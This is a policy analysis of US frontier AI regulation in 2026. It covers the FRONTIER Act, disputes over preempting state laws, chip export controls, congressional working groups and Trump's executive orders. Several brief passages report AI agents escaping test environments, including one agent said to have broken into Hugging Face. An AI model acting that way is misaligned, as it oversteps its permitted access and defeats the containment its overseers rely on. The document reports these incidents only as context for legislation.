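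Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. These emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. That would rule out using export controls for this purpose, as the administration arguably did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Developers would get deadlines, a hearing and the right to appeal to a court.

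### The case for the bill

The best argument for a federal law is that the government needs time to prepare. Bullock expects that AI may require serious government intervention within ten years, possibly within two. Only the federal government has the staff, money and legal authority to manage it, and an agency cannot acquire technical expertise in a few days during a crisis. On this view, Congress should set up an agency now, even if the first rules achieve little.

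Bullock also thinks the federal rules would be better than the state laws they copy. GAAIA took some of its disclosure language almost word for word from California's SB 53, but it let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for what companies publish. The department could then reject an empty safety framework, which California cannot realistically do. This only helps if the department is willing to use that power, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

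The sponsors put more weight on visible risks and on having one rule for the whole country. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. In a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, she argued that companies should have to disclose such incidents. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

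### The case against preemption

Most of GAAIA's critics accepted its safety duties but objected to its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Both comments appear in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

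GAAIA did not meet Steinhauser's test, because it would displace state laws that are not frontier safety laws. Trahan's own office confirmed that it would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on labelling AI content.

The courts could have extended the preemption further. Bullock compared it with *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the sales ban in effect regulated them. By the same reasoning, a court might strike down a state law protecting children from chatbots if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock was even more worried about laws that states had not yet written, since AI risks would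 probably grow during the three years in which states could not respond.

State politicians from both parties shared this concern. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter against the three-year freeze from 203 legislators in 42 states, who expected the technology industry to use the freeze in court against state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had written a frontier safety bill, signed the letter. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a Washington panel on 1 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). But he also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to the division of work in the FRONTIER Act.

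Narrowing the preemption won over several critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Lori Trahan's office. Bullock had judged GAAIA worse than no law, but called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while warning that it would be hard to pass. That comment comes from *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise from Trahan's office that leaves out opponents. The supporters it quotes are mostly policy and safety organisations, with no AI developers or labour unions.

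Some of the remaining objections are about drafting:

- The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. The bill gives developers at least a year to publish a framework, so immediate preemption could leave a long gap.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* complains that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but its official summary lists nothing like GAAIA's ban on retaliation.
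- *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the official who would run the whole system. That official would have 180 days to write the main rules.

The duration of the preemption is another problem. GAAIA's would have ended after three years, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no end date, so that act's narrower preemption may be permanent.

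Some conservatives also oppose preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An Obernolte–Trahan bill could therefore lose some Republicans who might accept its safety rules and some Democrats who want them.

### The bill after the midterms

By September the bill was awaiting action by the committee and the Speaker. That month 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, Saxena reports. One of them, Sam Liccardo of California, said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, but the bill was rewritten that month and apparently did not get a hearing.

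On 19 November, after the Democrats won the midterms, Trahan published a new summary of her rewritten bill, which would turn the preemption into a federal floor. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She has not released the full text, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

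Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question without answering it. A state might, for example, require incident reports within 48 hours but no audits. Its deadline would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but its law as a whole would be weaker. The 48-hour deadline would survive if courts compared the laws provision by provision, but it might not if they compared whole laws.

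The change also makes the bill less useful to industry. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the December panel that companies want one standard they can follow in every state. A floor would let California or New York keep adding to that standard. Trahan's revision probably makes the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House and harder to get through the Senate, where it would still need Republican votes.

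One alternative, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it in November. Congress cannot vote on it until its sponsors turn the outline into a bill.

### Chip export controls in the defence bill

Export controls on chips limit who can build frontier AI, but they do not exactly fit the definition of a frontier AI restriction because they bind companies that sell hardware, such as Nvidia, rather than those that build models. By December 2026, the controls were closer to becoming law than any federal duty on developers.

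The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others as powerful, and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, including those made by the Dutch company ASML, and give allied governments time to adopt similar rules.

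On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put all three into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Negotiators had not released the final text by 5 December, so the details are uncertain. Eastland reports that the ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. Negotiators had also softened the Match Act, so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so as in an earlier version.

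The defence bill itself still has to pass. In July the House approved its version by only 219 to 206, and a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 after Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

A veto is also unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump needs the bill's military funding and will have to sign almost anything attached to it. Steinhauser, an advocate for AI safety laws, was more cautious, giving a personal estimate of up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. The estimate was published on the day of Scott's approval.

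### Why the chip controls advanced

The obvious explanation is that lawmakers presented the chip export controls as protection against China. The race argument, that restrictions would make America lose its lead in AI, usually counts against regulation, but it supports chip controls because they restrict America's rival. Export controls also fit naturally in a defence bill, and they do not displace state laws, so their sponsors did not have to negotiate over preemption.

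But a similar measure failed in 2025 despite the national security argument for it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted that year's defence bill to include the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips before companies could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill. Banks now sponsors the AI Overwatch Act. The two measures had the same sponsor, legislative route and China argument, so none of these can explain the different result.

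The defence bill that Trump signed in December 2025 limited American investment in Chinese AI, among other technologies (Mayer Brown, *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule*, 2026). The Gain AI Act, which the bill left out, was also aimed at China, but it threatened the sales of a powerful American company whose chief executive was close to the president.

Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reportedly gives a scandal at Nvidia most of the credit for reviving bills that had stalled for more than a year. Such a scandal would be a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that raises an issue on the political agenda.

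The scandal cannot have started the effort. In July, more than three months before the story broke, Chow (2026) described the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The scandal more likely weakened the opposition. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both endorsed adding chip restrictions, and defending Nvidia became embarrassing for the White House.

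The bills had also become easier for their opponents to accept. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from the country. This one case is not enough to tell whether, without the scandal, the controls would still have passed for these reasons or Nvidia would have had them removed again.

### Where each measure was decided

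| Measure | Route | Result | Where it was decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Budget reconciliation | Removed 99–1 | Senate floor |
| Moratorium, December 2025 | Defence bill | Left out | Negotiations between party leaders |
| Gain AI Act, December 2025 | Defence bill | Left out | Negotiations over the final text |
| FRONTIER Act, July to December 2026 | Ordinary bill | No floor vote | House committee and leadership |
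| Chip controls, December 2026 | Defence bill | Approved for inclusion | Party leaders and committee chairs |

A few leaders and committee chairs made most of the decisions in private, before the stage at which a filibuster or veto could occur. They chose what to put in a larger bill or whether to schedule a smaller one. No filibuster or veto directly stopped any of these measures, but both still matter because leaders seldom spend time on a bill they expect to lose later.

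The clearest difference between the chip controls and the FRONTIER Act is support from party leaders. Johnson and Jeffries endorsed the chip controls, while Bullock described GAAIA's two main sponsors as relatively junior members who did not appear to have their leaders' backing. Supporting the FRONTIER Act also required leaders to take sides between companies and states, while supporting the chip controls mostly meant siding against China.

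House Republicans held up the FRONTIER Act in 2026, but they lose the power to do so when Democrats take control in January. Democrats will chair the committees and Jeffries is set to become Speaker, so Trahan will no longer need Republican permission for a hearing or a floor vote. The harder decisions will then be in the Senate and the White House, where Republicans have less reason to support a bill without Obernolte's backing or full preemption of state law.

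## What bipartisan working groups have produced

Obernolte and Trahan negotiated GAAIA as a pair, but Congress has also set up larger groups to seek bipartisan agreement on AI. Since 2023 these groups have published two major reports and endorsed many bills. None of that work has yet led to a federal law that binds frontier developers.

### What each kind of group can do

| Form | How it starts | What it can do | Example on AI |
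|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus | Members choose to join | Endorse bills and arrange briefings | AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, 2026 |
| Closed forum | A party leader invites guests | Let lawmakers hear from experts in private | Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 |
| Task force | Party leaders appoint the members | Consult experts and publish recommendations | House Task Force on AI, 2024 |
| Pair of sponsors | Two members from different parties agree to work together | Write and introduce a bill | Obernolte and Trahan, 2026 |
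| Select committee | A chamber votes to create it | Hold hearings, and issue subpoenas or write bills if the chamber allows | Proposed for 2027 |

A standing committee such as House Energy and Commerce has more power than most of these groups. Its chair decides which bills advance and usually holds the subpoena power, as The Rio Times explains in *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Even if a caucus or task force agrees on a bill unanimously, the bill can fail to advance if the chair isn't interested.

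### The Senate forums and roadmap

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a working group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. He wanted Congress to pass a bipartisan law within a year to encourage AI development and reduce its biggest risks, according to AP's *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum*.

The group held nine "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that neither the press nor the public could watch, and that the Senate never released a full record.

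In May 2024 the group published a roadmap instead of a bill. Its main proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI to at least $32 billion a year. (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* gives that sum as a three-year total.) The roadmap asked Senate committees to work out when developers should have to test a frontier model before release, but it did not propose a testing requirement.

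Hickok and Rotenberg blame the secrecy for part of this failure. Without public hearings, they argue, neither voters nor journalists understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg are not neutral, since they had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings. A counterexample to their argument is that Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings on AI that year, yet their licensing proposal got no further than Schumer's roadmap.

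### The House Task Force

Speaker Johnson and Jeffries set up the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in February 2024, with Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. They appointed 12 members from each party, drawn from 20 committees. The group consulted more than 100 experts and published its report on 17 December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Claims Journal, 2024).

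The House AI Task Force's report favoured regulating AI sector by sector and in small steps, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). This makes sense for AI in medicine or banking, where regulators already exist. But no agency oversees the development of general-purpose models, so relying on existing regulators does not settle how to oversee that development, which is the main question for frontier AI.

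The report described options for preemption, including federal floors, and recommended only a study of existing federal and state rules. Five months later the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with Obernolte's support.

The members admitted that they had not fully explored many important issues, including international cooperation and antitrust. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, still praised the report. *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* called the report's consensus a significant achievement, though the recommendations it highlighted were mostly general aims such as transparency and human oversight.

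The timing was also poor, because Congress had only a few working days left in 2024. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* judged quick action unlikely. Obernolte did not know whether the Task Force would continue, and it ended with that Congress.

### Three proposals followed to the end of 2026

Tracing what happened to a few of a group's proposals is a better test of its influence than counting its recommendations.

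The proposal closest to frontier policy was to put CAISI in statute, so that a president could not close it without Congress. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Obernolte sponsored a bill to give it a legal basis in 2024, before the Task Force published its report. In February 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Obernolte said he would try again (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). That June the administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name.

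A year later GAAIA included the proposal, which MeriTalk traces to the Task Force's recommendations. Congress had still not authorized CAISI at that point, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The House Science Committee oversees CAISI's parent agency and cleared the GAAIA bills that were left waiting for a floor vote after July 2026, so one of those bills probably contained the proposal. If it passes, it will protect a testing office but won't require any developer to submit a model.

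Congress did pass a law on a subject that Task Force members had picked out for quick action, intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not address frontier risks, and the Task Force deserves little of the credit for it, because the Senate had passed a version before the Task Force's report came out.

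The CREATE AI Act would give academic researchers permanent access to shared computing power and data. The Senate roadmap endorsed it by name in 2024. In September 2026, ten House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, were still asking party leaders to advance it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. The bill had not passed even though it promotes AI rather than restricting it, so resistance to regulation can't be the only reason these groups have produced so few laws.

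Obernolte and Lieu also tried to pass many recommendations at once by introducing the American Leadership in AI Act on 27 April 2026, 16 months after their report. The bill combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals. The summary in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, lists voluntary standards, research funding, training, penalties for AI fraud and support for whistleblowers. Apart from the whistleblower provision, little in the bill would constrain a frontier developer.

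Only about 2% of bills introduced in Congress become law, so a few stalled proposals do not prove that the working groups were useless. But their one clear success would probably have happened without them.

### Lieu's break with Obernolte over GAAIA

Less than six weeks after Lieu and Obernolte introduced their joint bill, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of GAAIA, and Lieu rejected it the same day.

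By then Lieu also co-chaired a Democratic group, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. Jeffries had announced it in December 2025. Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reports that Democrats from the old Task Force would have "key roles" in it. The senior Democrats on Energy and Commerce and on Science were co-chairs because of their positions, so the commission included the two people best placed to chair the FRONTIER Act's committees if Democrats won the House.

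The three co-chairs wrote in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), from Lieu's office, that GAAIA did not "meet the enormity of the moment". They added that many of the organisations they had consulted agreed it could not be a basis for productive dialogue.

Lieu said at a press conference the following week that the draft left out too many issues and had met "intense" opposition from civil rights, labour and AI safety groups, according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. He also criticised the sponsors for not building consensus before publishing, Legis1 reports. The commission would offer its own framework by the end of the year.

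These explanations don't show how much of the dispute was about preemption. Lieu may also have objected to being left out, or preferred to wait for his own commission's plan. The complaint that the 269-page draft covered too little is odd given its length, but it is consistent with the commission's plan being broader.

Trahan's account of the negotiations shows why two people could go further than the 24-member Task Force, which had agreed only to study preemption. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she and Obernolte did not start with preemption. She would accept it only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, because preemption without one, she said, would be a moratorium.

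But the trade committed nobody else. None of the draft's Democratic supporters (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) had served on the Task Force. Obernolte had spent most of 2024 working on AI policy with 12 Democrats, none of whom backed the draft at its release. This gives little support to the idea that working groups build enough trust for hard bargains.

The two sides kept working together. Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu, Foushee and six others signed the September letter that asked for the CREATE AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the letter urged the House to take up oversight and security bills immediately, after AI models had escaped from test environments. Six of the ten signers had served on the Task Force. But ExecutiveGov's list of the bills in the letter does not include the FRONTIER Act, so the signers could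 agree to act without settling their dispute over preemption.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Beyer was already a co-chair of an older AI caucus, but the new one is the first to focus on safety, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Whitesides's office.

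The founders were responding to incidents such as one in July, when an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. After a serious incident, the caucus plans to have developers, experts and officials brief members on what happened and what Congress could do. It will also endorse bills and help members who do not sit on the relevant committees influence them.

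Seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus has 29 members, of whom eight are Republicans, three of them from Utah. The caucus is a better guide to Republican interest than the Task Force because its members volunteered, while party leaders appointed equal numbers from each party to the Task Force. Six of the Task Force's 12 Democrats joined the caucus, but only two of its 12 Republicans did. Some of the members who didn't join had left Congress.

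Joining a caucus commits a member to very little. This one includes both Greg Casar, who wants to halt advanced AI development, and Obernolte, who wants one national standard. Even if all eight of its Republicans supported a frontier bill, they would provide only about a quarter of the extra votes Democrats need to override a veto in the House. Democrats would also need more votes in the Senate, which a House caucus can't provide.

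### The dispute over a select committee

Some Democrats want a body with more authority. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee on 9 September 2026, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on 24 September. Luján argued that AI falls under too many committees for the present system to keep up (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He wrote that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn about AI but could not carry out sustained oversight or produce legislation. He promised that a new committee would not displace the existing ones, but did not specify its jurisdiction.

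After the midterms, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado tried to use the Democratic leadership election to get a select committee. He asked both candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for one and withheld his endorsement. Van Hollen supported a joint committee, with members from both chambers. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was working on an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads. Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he had still not taken a position on a new committee, according to Lau and colleagues.

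The senators who stood to lose the most authority over AI were unenthusiastic about the idea. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not immediately endorse it, although he sponsors the strictest AI bill in Congress. Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chair, told WFTV that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming leaders were lobbying against a special panel, though Jeffries had declined in October to rule one out.

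These people are protecting their own power, but they also have a reasonable case. A new committee has to hire staff and agree on rules before it can do much, while existing committees already have both. Zoe Lofgren, who is about to take over the House Science Committee, has named AI as one of her legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. If a select committee could also block AI bills, sponsors would face one more veto point.

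The Center for American Progress disagrees. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the danger from AI systems automating AI research is too urgent to leave to the usual process. But joint committees usually can't send a bill to the floor of either chamber, so the select committee's proposals would probably go back to the committees it was meant to bypass.

In 2007, House Democrats created a select committee on global warming, but they gave it no power to write laws after John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, objected. It held hearings for four years. The main climate bill still went through Energy and Commerce, passed the House and died in the Senate. A select committee on AI with the same limits could investigate companies and educate members, but it would do little to bring a bill to a vote.

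### Whether these groups help or delay

The best argument for working groups is that few members of Congress understand AI, and a bill needs supporters who can explain it. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Jeffries's office, quotes Johnson as saying that the Task Force gave Congress a better understanding of the technology. Former Task Force members have since led several AI bills and the new caucus. But party leaders probably appointed people who already cared about AI. Obernolte, for instance, has a graduate degree in the subject, so he might well have written the same bills without a task force.

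Critics say the groups let Congress look busy. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that past groups failed to move bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. Hickenlooper told WFTV, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." Both reports put off the hardest choices, on mandatory testing and preemption. The evidence that the groups delayed legislation is weaker, because it is hard to show that a bill would have passed sooner without them.

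In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission with members from outside government, citing the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress enacted that commission's main proposal, a single head for the intelligence agencies, within five months of its report. But the commission held public hearings after attacks that had killed nearly 3,000 people, and no AI incident has created comparable pressure. Baird also wants Congress to take some steps immediately, including requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies.

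A commission can take more than a year to report. In March 2026 Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed one on AI and the workforce, which would have 13 months from enactment to deliver its final recommendations, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. On that timetable, a commission created in early 2027 would finish in 2028. The delay would matter little for licensing, which has almost no chance under Trump, but more for requirements on safety frameworks and incident reports, which Congress could pass in 2027.

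## Case histories from the White House

A president's priorities affect both what Congress attempts and what it passes. Executive orders are the best evidence of those priorities because they record what a president was willing to sign, but they are poor evidence of motive. Reporters writing about motive rely mostly on anonymous officials, who have their own side of the argument to defend.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed the first binding federal duty on frontier developers. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and published an AI Action Plan that July (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”*, 2025). The plan was mainly about faster innovation, more data centres and exports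 of American AI. But it also recommended that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, so the administration had some interest in testing well before Anthropic announced Mythos.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after House Republicans failed to get the state-law moratorium into the defence bill. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) says that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race, and that a patchwork of 50 sets of state rules makes this impossible.

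The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a law regulated commerce beyond the state's borders or conflicted with existing federal rules. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose the part of their federal broadband grants not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider whether to withhold discretionary grants from these states unless the states agreed not to enforce their AI laws.

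The order names only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But it also required the commerce secretary's list to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are largely disclosure laws, so the administration could have used this instruction against them.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the bill that it told White House advisers to draft for Congress. The text does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The list does not include catastrophic risk, though the advisers could add other topics.

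By early June 2026 the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law, according to Pillsbury (2026). That was a modest result after six months, and it did not involve a frontier safety law.

### The March 2026 recommendations

The draft for Congress, a four-page list of 27 recommendations, came out on 20 March 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, his special adviser on AI, prepared it. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) notes that Sacks's 130-day term in that post ended days later, though he went on advising Trump.

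The recommendations covered seven areas: child protection, infrastructure and small business, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce training, and preemption (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*, 2026). Existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors, and federal law would displace many state laws. The document also warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability (Holland & Knight, 2026). It did not explain how to turn its proposals into legislation (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation*, 2026).

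None of the seven areas was catastrophic risk or frontier model testing. The recommendations therefore show how the White House understood AI legislation a few weeks before Mythos.

### Mythos as a focusing event

Political scientists use focusing events to explain why governments suddenly take up problems they had neglected. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argued that a crisis can draw officials' attention to a problem, but that policy changes only if someone has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. These opportunities often pass quickly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined a focusing event more strictly, as a sudden and fairly rare event that harms a definable place or group, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to it, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time.

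If Mythos was a focusing event, frontier AI security should have been low on the White House agenda before April and high on it soon after. The response should also have addressed the danger Mythos revealed, using ideas people had already developed.

The announcement fits most of Birkland's definition. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. Nobody had suffered an attack, but the possible harm was specific, and security officials already knew how to think about it.

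The White House reacted within weeks. On 30 April it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to Jones Walker, and by May it had a draft order on AI and cybersecurity. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes the final order as the administration's first action to directly confront the national security implications of advanced models. Like the event it followed, the order is about hacking. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

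The main idea of the draft order also predated it. CAISI had signed testing agreements with frontier developers earlier in the year, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had proposed giving the government a period to "kick the tires" of new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft order as largely an extension of the CAISI arrangement.

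One case can't prove the theory, and people tend to identify focusing events only after a policy has changed. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits both Mythos and a similar model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, with changing the administration's approach, so a similar order might have come a few months later without Anthropic's announcement. Still, the contrast between the March recommendations and the May draft is hard to explain without some shock in between. The theory explains less about the order's strength, which depended on who could persuade the president.

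### The cancelled signing

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review compulsory. No text of that draft has come out, so it is weaker evidence than the later drafts. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had compared the idea to the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press notes that the text officials eventually had for Trump to sign expressly made review voluntary.

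The White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to the signing of an order on 21 May, then cancelled the event hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

| Who | Position on the May draft | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Against | His own public remarks |
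| David Sacks | Against | Anonymous officials |
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Against | Press reports |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | For | Press reports |
| Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives | For, and wanted compulsory tests | A signed letter |

Accounts of Sacks's role are detailed but not entirely consistent. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that he telephoned Trump on the morning of the signing without telling other officials. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, reports that he raised the industry's concerns the night before. In both accounts, he warned that voluntary review could become compulsory, slow American companies and help China. Kahn (2026) names both Sacks and Zuckerberg as key figures in the lobbying.

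Gizmodo also relays a more trivial explanation, that Trump was annoyed because some chief executives planned to send deputies. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes one anonymous source as saying that the president "just hates regulation". Trump's public explanation closely resembles the case Sacks reportedly made. That makes the reports about Sacks more believable, though Trump had held similar views for years and may not have needed much persuading.

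### What changed before 2 June

Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The May draft, which leaked in full, is almost the same as the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The only change that matters much is that developers would give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days early, down from up to 90 in the draft. The signed version also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the testing framework must consult, and changes some minor wording.

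In both versions, the period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and security firms on 1 October. The May draft would have allowed the government access from 3 July, but the signed order allows it from 1 September at the earliest. A developer can offer less time, or none, and the order gives officials no power to delay the release if they find a problem.

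Under the longer period, a company that took part would have released its models later than a rival that did not. The government would also have had more models to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models under review at any time if each review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

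Mondaq's account treats the cut as a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation. Politico, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called it a victory for the industry. Both descriptions can be true, since the security officials got an order that was lighter on companies than the earlier version. Trump said that the earlier version "could've been a blocker", according to a Hoover Institution commentary.

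The cut from 90 days to 30 did not address the objection Sacks reportedly raised in May, that a voluntary programme could become compulsory. The drafters had tried to meet this concern in section 3(c), which states that the section does not authorise any compulsory licence, approval or permit for releasing a model. That clause was in the draft Trump refused to sign, and the final order repeats it word for word.

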